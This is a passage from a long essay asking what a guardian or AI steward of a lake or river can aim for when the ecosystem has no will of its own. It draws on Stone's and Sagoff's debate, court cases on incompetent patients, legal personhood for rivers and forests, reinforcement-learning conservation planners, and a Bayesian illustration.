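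Damage can also become a lake's normal condition. The German freshwater research institute IGB (2025) reports that phosphorus in Lake Arendsee has been four to five times its natural level for decades, causing algal blooms and making the lake less attractive to visitors. A helper who compared Arendsee only with its condition the year before might find nothing wrong. If the residents' lake had been murky for thirty years, the same helper would count removing the bream as damage.

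| Judgement | What it compares the system with |
|---|---|
| The fire damaged the forest | The forest the day before |
| Putting out every fire damages the forest | The forest with its past pattern of fires |
| The dams damaged Kootenay Lake | The lake before the dams |
| Removing the bream would damage the lake | The murky lake as it is now |
| Leaving the lake murky prolongs the damage | The lake before fertiliser reached it |

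Even leaving things alone can count as harm, depending on what it is compared with. In one of Yang and colleagues' layouts, the bystander starts in a corner, trapped by a box. The assistant learns to leave the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowering the bystander because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed them, although one that did nothing would have left them just as trapped.

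A rule against damage therefore clearly forbids draining the lake, because that would count as damage against any likely baseline. The rule offers hardly any guidance about the bream until someone has chosen a baseline.

### Reversible actions

A helper who is unsure of the standard might prefer actions that people can undo. This makes sense in an assistance game, because a machine that has misread someone's goal can learn more and correct its mistake. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and a helper is 60 per cent confident that clear water is better than murky water. Choosing clear water permanently now is worth 0.6 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 1 minus the value lost through the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.4.

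This calculation assumes that the helper will eventually find out what the system is for. There may be no such fact about a lake. Waiting would still give the residents time to make up their minds, but the helper would then be protecting their choice.

It can also be hard to tell which actions are reversible. A steward who cuts a lake's phosphorus supply back to its old level, for example, may not get clear water back. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* describes a computer model in which a clear lake turns murky if its daily phosphorus supply rises from 3 to 4 milligrams per square metre, and stays murky until the supply falls to about 1.3. Removing fish can have a lasting effect too. Scheffer points out that a temporary reduction in their number can often switch a murky lake to a stable clear state.

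Few actions are reversible in every respect. The association could restock the lake with bream, but it couldn't revive the ones it had killed. A fisheries manager might not mind this, but someone who cared about each fish would. Whoever applies the rule has to decide which losses must be recoverable. Waiting can also have permanent effects, since the last seeds of the old water plants might die in the mud while the residents debate.

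Even so, a preference for reversible actions demands less of a helper than a complete standard of good does. The association could fence off one bay with a fine net, remove the bream and let the residents swim there for a few summers before they decided about the rest of the lake. If they didn't like the result, they could take out the net, and the bay would probably soon be as murky as before.

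## What do the legal guardians of rivers go by?

In several countries, a river or forest now has a guardian, a person or body with legal authority to speak and act for it. The guardian may have to tell a judge or minister what the river or forest needs, which requires some idea of what would be good for it.

### Stone's lawn and Sagoff's ski resort

In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects. At the time, a factory that polluted a stream was usually liable only to the landowners downstream, and only for their own losses. Stone imagined pollution that does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream but costs the landowners who sue only $3,000. If cleaner machinery costs more than $3,000 a year, the factory may prefer to pay them and keep polluting, and none of the money goes to repairing the stream.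 Stone wanted a guardian to sue in the stream's name. The court would count the damage to the stream, and the award would pay for dredging and restocking it. The guardian could also inspect the stream, monitor what flowed into it and speak for it at public hearings.

Stone expected people to object that no guardian could know what a river needs. He replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water, because the blades were dry and yellowing, bald spots appeared, and the grass no longer sprang back when he walked on it. He thought he could judge this with more certainty than the Attorney General could judge whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a court ruling. Lawyers make decisions for abstract clients every day, so he saw no reason they couldn't do the same for a stand of pines suffering from smog.

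He admitted in a footnote that the argument gets weaker as the client gets larger. It is easier to say that the pines want the smog to stop than to say that the mountain, or the planet, cares whether the pines survive. Lawns are also an unusually easy case, because the grass plants all need much the same thing and the owner wants the lawn green. A river contains thousands of species with different needs, and the people along its banks want different things from it.

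In *On Preserving the Natural Environment* (1974), the philosopher Mark Sagoff used the example of the lawn against Stone. Nature was unlikely to maintain Stone's lawn, so watering it with a hose was a step towards an artificial environment. He argued that if need is what counts, forest trees that choke one another as they compete for light would be happier in a timber company's neat rows. Stone had written his article partly to influence a lawsuit over Walt Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. Sagoff asked why Mineral King wouldn't want to host a ski resort after doing nothing for a billion years, and joked that its slopes and snow made its wishes obvious.

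A defender of Stone could answer that smog visibly injures pines, while a valley shows no sign of injury from a lack of ski lifts. This is a good answer for the pines, but a guardian who says that roads and hotels injure the valley has already chosen a baseline against which to measure injury.

Sagoff also doubted that guardians would side with environmentalists, since governments would choose them under pressure from lobbyists. Stone worried that nobody would have a personal reason to watch a river's guardian, as relatives do with a child's guardian and beneficiaries do with a trustee. He suggested having the state's attorney general supervise these guardians, as is often done with charitable trusts. An attorney general could probably catch a guardian who took money from a developer. It would be much harder to correct an honest guardian who was wrong about what the valley needed, because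 the attorney general would have no better way of finding out.

### The indifferent lake

Stone later gave up the idea that rivers and lakes have wants. In his 1987 book *Earth and Other Ethics*, he called a lake "utterly indifferent" to its own condition, even if fish thrive in clean water one year and nothing survives in the mud the next, in a passage quoted in David Takacs's *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene* (2022). Stone wondered what the lake's guardian could then tell a court.

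Stone had already discussed such cases in *Should Trees Have Standing? Revisited*, where he called things without sentience "disinterested entities", meaning that they have no interests. He argued that the law could take account of them without contradicting itself, but that this left open whether doing so would be wise or moral. He thought that answering that question required more than one moral theory, with different principles for different kinds of thing. He also now favoured only legal "considerateness" for natural objects, a weaker status than having rights.

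Gary Varner's *Do Species Have Standing?* (1987) called this retreat unnecessary and undesirable. Varner pointed out that the American Endangered Species Act of 1973 already protects species as its beneficiaries, so they have legal rights, whatever we call them. He thought Stone should have kept his proposal and questioned his critics' idea of an interest.

Varner was right that a legislature can protect something without first proving that it has feelings. But the Endangered Species Act also tells officials what to aim for, which is to keep a species from dying out and help it recover. A lake's guardian has no comparable aim until somebody supplies one. A broader idea of interests might not provide it. Varner's own account of interests, which relied on natural selection, would help a tree's guardian more than a lake's.

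Stone (2010), in the third edition of *Should Trees Have Standing?*, describes a power company in Florida that used river water for cooling and returned it just as clean but warmer. Water plants flourished in the warmth, and the manatees that ate them multiplied, while other populations declined. The river's guardian would have to decide whether to sue the company or thank it. Ecologists can predict which populations will grow and which will shrink, but Stone writes that "Humans prefer, not rivers," and concludes that the guardian cannot appeal to what the river would like.

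He saw the same difficulty in a warming forest where beetles that used to freeze in winter now survive and attack the trees. A judge who appoints a guardian for the trees might have to appoint one for the beetles. Decades later, according to Legal Planet's *Standing for trees, redux*, Sagoff was still objecting that nature is not a single thing and that its parts are constantly in conflict. Stone thought that legislatures should set the priorities in these conflicts, because he could give no ultimately convincing reason for preferring marine mammals to cod and did not expect a judge to find one.

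His solution was for the guardian to argue for whatever condition the law prescribes, and for the law to define that condition without referring to the river's own interests. He offered a mangrove swamp in Puerto Rico as proof that this can work. After an oil tanker damaged the swamp, the tanker's operators had to pay the estimated cost of restoring it, and no one had to establish whether the swamp minded the damage. Legislators could even protect something purely for human purposes. For example, if they feared a collapse of the ocean's food supply, they could give plankton legal rights and let its guardian sue at the first sign of harm, without having to prove that any person had lost anything.

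Stone's 2010 proposal is much easier to defend than his 1972 one, but it changes the guardian's job. The guardian enforces a standard that other people have written, much as an inspector enforces a building code, and is no longer supposed to find out what the river needs.

### Patients who had never been able to choose

Stone took his original model from the guardians of people who cannot manage their own affairs. American judges have used two main tests to decide on medical treatment for such people. Under substituted judgement, they try to choose what the patient would choose if able to, and under the best interests test, they choose what would do the patient most good. If a woman in a coma had often told her friends that she would refuse a ventilator, her guardian can use substituted judgement to turn it down, even if doctors think it would benefit her.

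The first test becomes strange when a patient has never been able to form a view. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had lived in institutions for most of his life, and had a mental age under three. He could communicate only by gestures and grunts. When he developed leukaemia, doctors thought chemotherapy had a 30 to 50 per cent chance of bringing a remission, which would probably last two to thirteen months. In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts explained why it had approved a decision not to treat him. It said it was applying substituted judgement, and asked what he would choose if he were competent but took into account that he was not.

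Most people with Saikewicz's illness choose chemotherapy, as the court acknowledged, but they know why they feel sick and can hope to get better. He would have felt only pain and fear, and staff would probably have had to restrain him. These are good reasons for sparing him the treatment, but they are all about how it would have affected him, and none comes from a choice or opinion of his. The court called its test substituted judgement, but in practice it was weighing his welfare.

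New York's highest court faced a similar case in 1981 and refused to use the test at all. John Storar was 52, had a mental age of about 18 months, and was dying of bladder cancer. He was losing blood and needed regular transfusions, which he disliked, and his mother wanted them to stop. The judges thought it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were competent. They repeated an expert's remark that this was like asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" They treated him as the law treats a small child and held that the transfusions should have continued, since they did not cause him excessive pain and let him carry on with his usual activities. (He had died before they ruled.)

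One can disagree with the decision about Storar and still accept the judges' point about the test. Substituted judgement needs evidence of what the patient would want, such as things she once said or the way she used to live. Without any, the guardian has to invent her choice. A lake's guardian would also have to imagine a lake that could weigh up clear and murky water, and that would hardly be a lake any more.

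The judges in Storar's case could still use the best-interests test because he could be in pain or comfortable, lively or exhausted. The test would work for many animals too. Stone mentions a woman in San Francisco whose will required her dog to be put down when she died. He argues that somebody should have been able to ask a court to make them the dog's guardian, and that guardian would have had an easy case to make. But Stone rejected the test for rivers because he thought a river "can neither be benefited nor harmed in any ordinary sense".

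### Four guardianships at work

The lawmakers and judges who have created guardians for rivers and forests have mostly done what Stone eventually suggested. They have written down some values and chosen people to speak for them.

New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in a 2017 Act, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the river, who had sought recognition of their rights in it since the nineteenth century. Two guardians, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, act together in the river's name. They must uphold four values set out in the Act: that the river is a source of physical and spiritual sustenance, that it flows as a whole from the mountains to the sea, that the tribes and the river are inseparable, and that the many streams that run into it form a single river. The parts of the riverbed that used to belong to the government now belong to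 the river. The guardians look after them on its behalf and administer a fund of 30 million New Zealand dollars. Under many other laws, officials who make decisions about the river must take account of its legal status and the four values.

These values give the guardians more to go on than a general wish for a healthy river. The second value, for example, gives them a clear reason to object to the hydroelectric scheme that has diverted water from the Whanganui's headwaters for decades. But the diversion continues, because the Act left existing permits alone and did not give the river ownership of its water. The values have had a clearer effect on planning. When the town of Whanganui began rebuilding its port, the council and the tribes used all four to guide the work. The river itself has changed less, and still carries a lot of mud from eroding farmland in the hills.

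Te Urewera, a forested mountain region that is the homeland of the Tūhoe people, stopped being a national park and became a legal person in 2014. Tūhoe now appoint six of the nine members of the board that manages it, and the conservation minister appoints the other three. The board can approve management plans, make bylaws and decide on permits, so it has much more direct control than the guardians of the Whanganui. Its Act recognises Te Urewera's value for its own sake and calls for preserving its native plants and animals, the connection between Tūhoe and the land, and the public's opportunity to enjoy it. This gives the board some guidance if deer are destroying young trees, because deer are not native. It gives much less guidance on whether to allow more visitors if they would make the place less quiet for everyone.

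In the Australian state of Victoria, the Birrarung Council speaks for the Yarra River, which runs through Melbourne. Under a 2017 Act, the river is "one living and integrated natural entity", and at least two of the council's members must be Aboriginal elders from the river's traditional owners. According to Takacs, the council also included people from a river protection group, a landscape architect, a farmer and an environmental lawyer. The Act's principles cover recreation and culture as well as the environment. The council advises the minister but cannot give orders, and it probably could not go to court for the river. By 2022 it had helped complete a ten-year plan for the river and was arguing that people should treat the land along its banks as one continuous park. One of its members, the legal scholar Erin O'Donnell, notes that none of the rivers around the world recently made legal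 persons has a legal right to its own flow.

The Atrato runs through rainforest in north-western Colombia, where illegal gold miners have dredged its bed and polluted it with mercury. Afro-Colombian and Indigenous communities depend on it for food and water. In 2016, Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that the river had rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration, and linked these rights to the communities' right to look after their territory according to their own customs. The environment ministry represents the river for the government, and seven women and seven men from local organisations act as its community guardians. The court also ordered the authorities to clean the river, stop the illegal mining and make sure people had enough to eat.

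The guardians of the Atrato have had little trouble deciding what the river needs, since mercury harms the fish and the people who eat them. Protecting the river has been much harder, because even guardians with an excellent case can achieve little if the state does not control the riverbank. Armed groups profit from the gold, and illegal mining was still polluting the river in 2025. The communities have gained official recognition and a role in planning, which matters to people the government had long neglected.

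### Why a judge struck down the Lake Erie Bill of Rights

In 2014, toxic algae in Lake Erie left hundreds of thousands of people in and around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. Fertiliser from farms was a major cause of the algae. Five years later, the city's voters adopted the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and allowed any resident to sue on the lake's behalf. A family farm challenged the law the next day because its owners feared they could be liable for fertilising their fields.

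A federal judge, Jack Zouhary, struck the measure down in February 2020, mainly because it was too vague. The US Constitution requires a law to give people fair warning of what it forbids, and he could not tell which actions would stop a lake from flourishing. Catching fish, dredging a riverbed, planting corn or removing an invasive species might all do so. He also held that Toledo had exceeded its powers, since a city cannot override state law or regulate a lake that borders four states and two countries.

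The residents' association would face the same vagueness if it adopted Toledo's wording. Taking the bream out of their lake might help it to flourish, or might interfere with its natural evolution. Zouhary suggested that Toledo could probably protect Lake Erie with a more carefully written law, and mentioned that Madison, Wisconsin, had restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus. A rule like that doesn't require anyone to know what is good for a lake, because a farmer can tell from the label whether a fertiliser contains phosphorus.

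Broad wording can sometimes work. Stone mentions that Ecuador's constitution has, since 2008, given nature the right to exist and to "maintain and regenerate its vital cycles", which is hardly more precise than Toledo's measure. In 2021, Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature to stop mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest with many rare species. The judges were willing to work out what the words required. They also had a fairly easy case, because digging up the forest could have wiped out some of those species. It would have been much harder to use the same wording to choose between two states of a lake that could both support life.

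### "I am the River and the River is me"

Takacs thinks Stone lacked imagination when he asked what a lake's guardian could say. In his view, the communities that live with a river and depend on it care about its condition and know it well enough to speak for it. He also quotes the lawyer Cormac Cullinan, who believes we can learn a river's nature from how it behaves. Rivers rush over rocks near their source, meander across the plains lower down and flood from time to time. This is useful to someone deciding whether to straighten a river or cut it off from its floodplain. It would be less useful to someone with a murky lake, because a lake that stays murky is also behaving naturally.

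The Māori tribes of the Whanganui challenge Stone's question more fundamentally. Their Māori saying, which in English means "I am the River and the River is me", became the third of the values in the 2017 Act. Stone pictured a guardian trying to work out what a silent client wanted. For these tribes, people and river belong to one family and were never separate parties, so the guardian has to ask how people should live with the river and what they owe it. Tūhoe took a similar approach in their plan for Te Urewera, which is meant to manage people for the benefit of the land instead of managing the land.

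The river's good does not seem to depend only on what the tribe's members want. Someone who shares Shah's view of the rainforest might disagree, and say that the tribe is the real principal and "the river" is another name for what its members want. But if the tribe voted to fill the river with sewage, its members would be failing in a duty, and they could tell one another so in the terms of their own tradition. An outside helper would still have to learn about those duties from the people who have them, so the helper has people to consult, who can also object. A company's directors are in a similar position when they answer to a court for their loyalty to the company.

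People who share this outlook can still disagree about what it requires. In 2022, the Tūhoe tribal authority began demolishing dozens of old public huts in Te Urewera, which it considered run-down and planned to replace. A Tūhoe man went to court to save the huts because local families and hunters still used them. The High Court ruled in 2023 that the demolition was unlawful, partly because the board had not prepared the annual plan that its Act required. The judge did not have to decide whether Te Urewera was better off with the huts.

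## What have AI stewards of nature been designed to pursue?

A river's human guardians can work with a vague standard and argue about its meaning when a dispute arises, but people who design an AI steward usually have to be more definite. A system that learns by trial and error learns by trying to raise a score, so someone has to write the scoring rule. Even a chatbot that speaks for a river needs instructions about what to treat as the river's interests. Many of these designs are thought experiments, simulations or works of art, but they show what their makers would ask a machine to do for nature.

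### The wildness creator

In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) asked whether a learning system could keep a place wild without people continually intervening. They imagined a "wildness creator" that would monitor a site with sensors and act on it with machinery. It would learn for itself how best to strengthen nonhuman influences "while countering all forms of human influence" (quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's commentary on the paper, also titled *Designing Autonomy*). In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Atlantic, Yong suggests that it might block out artificial light, redirect water, destroy litter or send drones to kill invasive species. Nobody has built one, and Cantrell told Yong that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and that he didn't want conservation to go in that direction.

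Ellis, an ecologist, worried that people who look after natural places tend to over-curate them until they match whatever the caretakers' culture considers important. He gave the example of COTSBot, an underwater robot that Australian scientists developed to protect the Great Barrier Reef. It recognises crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and kills them by injection. But the starfish are native to the reef, and their numbers sometimes surge naturally. Ellis hoped that a machine might find strategies that people would never consider, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did.

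AlphaGo's designers could tell it what counts as winning. "Less human influence" is also an objective that somebody chose, but it isn't obviously the right one. A machine that pursued it would let forest close over the clearings that Indigenous people kept open by burning. At the residents' lake, it would keep out fertiliser because that comes from farms, and the water might clear as a result. But it would also let the lake fill with silt and turn into marsh, since only people would dredge it. It would have a reason to remove bream that an angling club had stocked but not bream that had swum in from a stream, even though both would have the same effect on the mud and the water plants.

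The objective also leaves much undecided once people are excluded. Inhabiting the Anthropocene asks whether the machine could cull a species that was becoming unusually common. A driverless car has a destination and traffic rules, but conservation biologists defend different goals, such as saving rare species, keeping common ones abundant and preserving a particular mix. The organisms would also evolve in response to the machine. If its drones recognised weeds by leaf shape, for example, weeds that looked like native plants would spread. This would count as a nonhuman influence, though probably not one the designers wanted.

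In *'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, Galaz and Mouazen (2017) pointed out in reply that choosing among conservation goals always involves values, and they called for the algorithms to be transparent. If people could see why a drone had killed a plant, they could object that it had confused "foreign" with "harmful". This is a good reason to demand transparency, but it wouldn't settle which plants the drone ought to kill. Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy, had a different objection. He told Yong that conservationists had learned they can protect nature only if people are invested in caring for it, and that designing a machine to keep people out contradicts this.

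In 2019, the artists Tega Brain, Julian Oliver and Bengt Sjölén made Asunder, an artwork in which a digital "environmental manager" simulates changes that would keep the planet within safe environmental limits. According to Real Life's *Decision Trees*, its solutions include moving Silicon Valley to the lithium mines of Chile and redesigning Dubai's entire coastline. The essay notes that nobody has settled what a "winning" ecosystem would look like, whereas Go has a clear way to decide who has won. The artwork exaggerates, but one would expect similarly absurd plans from a machine told only to meet a few limits.

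### Choosing which areas to protect

Researchers have done much more detailed work on a narrower task, deciding which areas to protect when money is limited. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie and Chapman, 2021) recommended the method for setting fishing quotas and managing ecosystems near tipping points, because it is a way to choose actions in a changing and uncertain world.

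Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, introduced CAPTAIN, a program that works on a map divided into cells. In each area, it observes which species are present, sometimes how many individuals there are, and what protection would cost. It can protect areas, which keeps human disturbance there low, until the budget runs out. The researchers trained it in simulated worlds where disturbance increased and the climate changed. The reward was the total value of the species that survived, and they usually gave every species the same value.

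When CAPTAIN surveyed the whole system at every step, it saved an average of 26 per cent more species over 250 simulations than a program that chose areas at random. The advantage fell to 20 per cent with a single accurate survey at the start, but was 24.9 per cent with repeated surveys that recorded only which species were present and contained the kind of errors volunteers make. A manager with a limited budget might therefore do better to keep sending out volunteers than to pay for one perfect survey.

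Silvestro and colleagues then changed the reward to value species by their commercial worth, such as the price of timber, and the program cut species losses by only 10.9 per cent compared with random choice. When they rewarded the amount of land protected, the program protected 27.6 per cent more cells by buying the cheapest ones, but 13.6 per cent more species died out than under random choice. The second result matters because governments often set conservation targets as a share of land or sea, including the international target of protecting 30 per cent by 2030.

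The experiment is good evidence that the area protected is a poor substitute for the number of species saved, but it doesn't show that the number of species is the right thing to count. Someone who mainly wanted large areas free of roads and mines could conclude from the same figures that the species-saving program wastes money on expensive land.

CAPTAIN also did well against Marxan, the most widely used planning software. When both could add protected areas gradually and CAPTAIN could keep monitoring the system, CAPTAIN lost fewer species than Marxan in 77.2 per cent of simulations. Silvestro and colleagues also tried both programs on data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, aiming to protect at least a tenth of every species' range. CAPTAIN met the goal for all the species in 68 per cent of its runs, and Marxan in at most 2 per cent. The trees' ranges came from statistical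 models, and nobody tested the plans by protecting the chosen areas.

A successor study, *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026), used data on 583 marine species around New Zealand to compare several ways of training the program to choose 17,000 cells to protect. It projected that without any protection, 12 species would be endangered and 60 critically endangered. With the original training method, four were endangered and five critically endangered when the program chose 1,000 cells at a time. When it chose 50 at a time, none were endangered and five were critically endangered. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing fewer cells at a time rather than from a better learning method.

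They also gave one version a more detailed way of predicting its future rewards. That version's projected results were close to those of the other programs that chose 50 cells at a time, but its choice of cells differed from theirs by 48 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figure may not mean much. Still, two plans can do about equally well for marine species while closing different fishing grounds. The choice between them would matter to fishing crews, but the species counts would hardly help a government make it. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) is about how such programs could change who has power over environmental decisions.

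Planners may also care more about avoiding disaster than about the average result. Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried training a program only on the worst quarter of its simulated outcomes, but this didn't help because the simulated disturbances were too mild to change the final species counts. They recommend testing a wider range of climates before anyone relies on this approach. They intend such tools to inform human decisions rather than carry them out.

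### Restoring the Atlantic Forest

Programs can also choose which damaged land to restore. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, adapted CAPTAIN for this and gave it three aims at once. Its reward is

R = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × savings

The carbon term measures how much of the carbon lost to human disturbance the land has regained. The biodiversity term measures how much of each species' population lives in restored areas, and gives species in the most threatened category 64 times the weight of those in the safest. The savings term is higher when the restored land costs less. The researchers chose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the measure of biodiversity. They note that a recent catalogue lists more than 570 such measures.

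They applied the program to 3,789 species of trees and shrubs in the Atlantic Forest of South America. Each plan restored about 30 per cent of the region, and w₃ was always 0.5.

| Plan | Weight on carbon | Weight on biodiversity | Predicted carbon gain (tonnes per hectare) | Species left outside restored areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | 0.5 | 0 | 69.3–70.0 | 42–55 |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 54.3–58.8 | 3–16 |
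| Biodiversity only | 0 | 0.5 | 30.1–36.9 | 2–8 |

The carbon plan and the biodiversity plan shared only 34.5 per cent of their land. Two random selections, each covering 30 per cent of the region, would share about 30 per cent of their land, so the overlap was barely more than chance. Both programs had the same information about the forest, and either plan could reasonably be called "restoring the Atlantic Forest".

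The equal-weights plan gives up less than a quarter of the carbon and leaves out far fewer species, which makes it look like an attractive compromise, though the predictions depend on some generous assumptions. The model treats restoration as removing all disturbance from a cell at once. It also moves any species that occupies enough restored land to a safer category, so part of the predicted fall in extinction risk follows from how the model defines risk. Growth rates and sensitivity to disturbance were partly random guesses. Silvestro and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and say that real decisions would also depend on local communities, politics and the supply of seedlings.

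Buyers of environmental credits might set the weights. In simulations where landowners could sell only carbon credits, priced so that the carbon plan broke even, the biodiversity plan recovered only about half its costs. When landowners earned as much for each species that was no longer threatened as for one unit of carbon credit, a plan with a small weight on biodiversity made a profit of more than 10 per cent. A company restoring land for profit would have a strong reason to choose whichever weights the market paid for.

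In *BoreaRL*, Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) simulated a managed northern forest in which programs have to balance several aims as the climate changes. They found that current methods still struggle to do this reliably.

### Adding the neighbours' preferences

Local people may object to a plan made from maps of species and costs. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose adding local people's views to CAPTAIN's reward. Residents could choose between two plans, mark sacred sites or hunting grounds on a map, or explain their concerns in words, which a language model would convert into numbers. A further weight would determine how much these views count relative to the biological targets, and setting it to zero would remove their influence on the plan.

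The proposal also deals with disagreement among residents. Suppose hunters, miners and fishers rate plan A at 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and plan B at 6, 6 and 5. Plan A has the higher average, about 6.7 against 5.7, but the fishers would be badly off. Silvestro and colleagues would have the program choose plan B, because they want the worst-served group to do as well as possible. They recognise that there may be no plan that satisfies everyone, and suggest that the program could then produce several acceptable plans for people to discuss.

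Before asking real residents, they would test the software on language models playing local officials and community representatives. They insist that these simulated residents could never replace real ones, partly because the models have learned so little from Indigenous sources. The proposal handles human disagreement sensibly and would make a plan more answerable to the people who have to live with it. But the forest has no say, and the part of the reward that represents it is still whatever biological target the planners chose.

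### Rivers and trees that speak

Some designers have tried to give ecosystems a voice with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The design studio Superflux made a model that speaks as the River Roding, which flows into the Thames in London. According to Parcitypatory's *If A River Could Speak…*, the model draws on scientific data, government reports and local people's observations. In a Design Museum exhibition, it spoke as a river in pain about sewage, concrete and flooding. The studio wanted visitors to feel empathy as well as concern.

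Anyone could check the model's statements about sewage against official records, but the pain came from the designers' idea of how a river ought to feel. They could have used the same data to create a river that was proud of how fast it runs between its concrete banks. HOLO's *AI Critic Dan McQuillan Rebuts Proposed Ecological AI* (2023) quotes McQuillan objecting to an earlier version of the studio's idea on the grounds that neither rivers nor communities need AI to speak for them. He also argued that nobody can discuss sewage properly without mentioning privatisation and debt. The studio could presumably add both to the model's instructions, but it would then be deciding the river's politics as well as its feelings.

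Some projects give trees voices too. Telangana Today (2026) describes a chestnut tree in Dublin with sensors that feed a language model, which talks to people with its own personality. For *Tree Correspondents*, the studio Uncharted Limbo combined sensor readings with satellite data, worked with environmental scientists to interpret them, and published the results as reports by the trees, each with its own persona. These projects use real measurements from living trees, so a request for water is probably right if the soil is dry. But a gardener could learn the same thing from the moisture reading. The voice adds no evidence that the tree needs water, though it may usefully persuade more people to water it.

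The wildlife biologist Gal Zanir founded Nature Perspectives, which lets people talk to a language model speaking as a natural entity. Participedia reports that he wants the conversations to resemble an interactive documentary, based on ecological evidence rather than invented stories. This should reduce factual mistakes, but it would help less if someone asked a model speaking as the residents' lake whether it wanted to be clear.

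An AI that speaks for nature could have more influence if people consulted it before making decisions. The World Design Organization presents a project in rural Japan that creates AI personas for nature and brings them into village life and local governance. Its account lists expected results, such as greater environmental awareness, but no measured ones. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (Zettna, 2026) reports on a workshop where human-computer interaction researchers discussed a talking AI that represented nonhumans in crisis planning. They paid most attention to choices such as the voice and how realistic it should be, and the paper concludes that giving nonhumans a voice is not "a neutral act of translation".

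The workshop recorded what researchers thought about such voices, but not whether a voice led to better plans. To find out whether a voice changes decisions, researchers could give similar groups the same planning problem and provide the voice to only some of them. They could also ask two teams of designers to build a voice for the same lake from the same data. If one voice recommended removing the bream and the other recommended leaving the lake alone, the planners would know that the difference came from the designers.

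### A forest that owns itself

Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire went further in a 2016 paper about the terra0 project. According to Real Life, the owners of a forest would transfer it to a computer program, which would use satellite images and other monitoring to estimate the forest's size and economic value. The program could manage the land at a profit, repay the original owners and then buy neighbouring forests.

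Of all these designs, terra0 comes closest to treating the forest as its own principal, since no person would own the land or collect the profits. But the program has to stay solvent, and its success would be easy to measure in money and hectares. Suppose a hectare of mixed forest earned 50 euros a year and a hectare of fast-growing pine earned 200. A program designed to expand could do so faster by replacing the mixed forest with pine. It would then own more forest, but many of the original forest's plants and animals would be gone. Its designers could forbid this by requiring a certain mix of species, but they would then have to choose the mix.

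The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder has suggested a similar arrangement for animals. An AI would identify itself with a particular pod of whales, use sensors to work out what they prefer, and sue polluters or pay for political campaigns on their behalf. In one respect, this makes more sense than a forest that buys land. Whales avoid some places and return to others, so the AI would have at least some preferences to get right or wrong.

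## Does the AI's interpretation replace the will of any principal?

If Schroeder's whales kept leaving a bay that their AI thought they liked, the AI would have evidence that it had misread them. An AI steward of the residents' lake would not get this kind of evidence. Suppose it decides that clear water is good for the lake, removes the bream and plants waterweed, and the water turns murky again within two years. The AI has learned something about the lake, perhaps that the mud still holds too much phosphorus, but it has no evidence about whether clear water was the right aim. It would have none if the water had stayed clear, either.

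A human principal's objection is evidence about the goal. The Minecraft player who broke a single block showed her assistant how high she wanted the walls. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour" among the principles of assistance games. We can learn a lot about how a lake works from its behaviour, but nothing about which standard of good to apply to it.

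An AI steward could be honest, well informed and very good at managing lakes, and still act only on its own interpretation of what is good for this one. That interpretation would not replace the lake's will, because the lake never had one, but it would settle what the steward should aim for and when it has got it wrong, as a principal's will ordinarily does. It could also displace the wills of the residents. They used to argue about the bream, but a steward that reports what "the lake needs" may persuade them that the question is settled.

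### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Suppose the steward considers only two standards. It gives "clear is good" a probability of 0.6 and "turbid is good" a probability of 0.4. It then clears the water several times, and each time the lake returns to turbidity. To update its beliefs, it needs to know how likely this was under each standard. But the phosphorus and the fish behave the same way whichever standard is correct, so the two likelihoods should be equal. If both are 0.8, the steward's new belief in "clear is good" is

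(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6

which is where it started. Any other shared likelihood would cancel in the same way, and a century of measurements would make no difference.

Now suppose that the steward assumes systems seek what they return to. Repeated return to turbidity then has a probability of 0.9 if turbid is good and 0.1 if clear is good. Its belief in "turbid is good" becomes

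(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

The lake behaved the same as before, so the whole rise from 0.4 to 0.86 comes from the assumption. A steward could just as easily assume that damaged systems get stuck, as people with panic disorder do. Under that assumption, if clear water is good, the turbid lake is the damaged one and should keep returning to turbidity. The same observation would then make the steward more confident that clear water is good.

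| The steward's assumption | Likelihood of repeated return if clear is good | Likelihood if turbid is good | Final belief in "clear is good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lake's behaviour has no connection with its good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Systems seek what they return to | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Damaged systems get stuck | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 |

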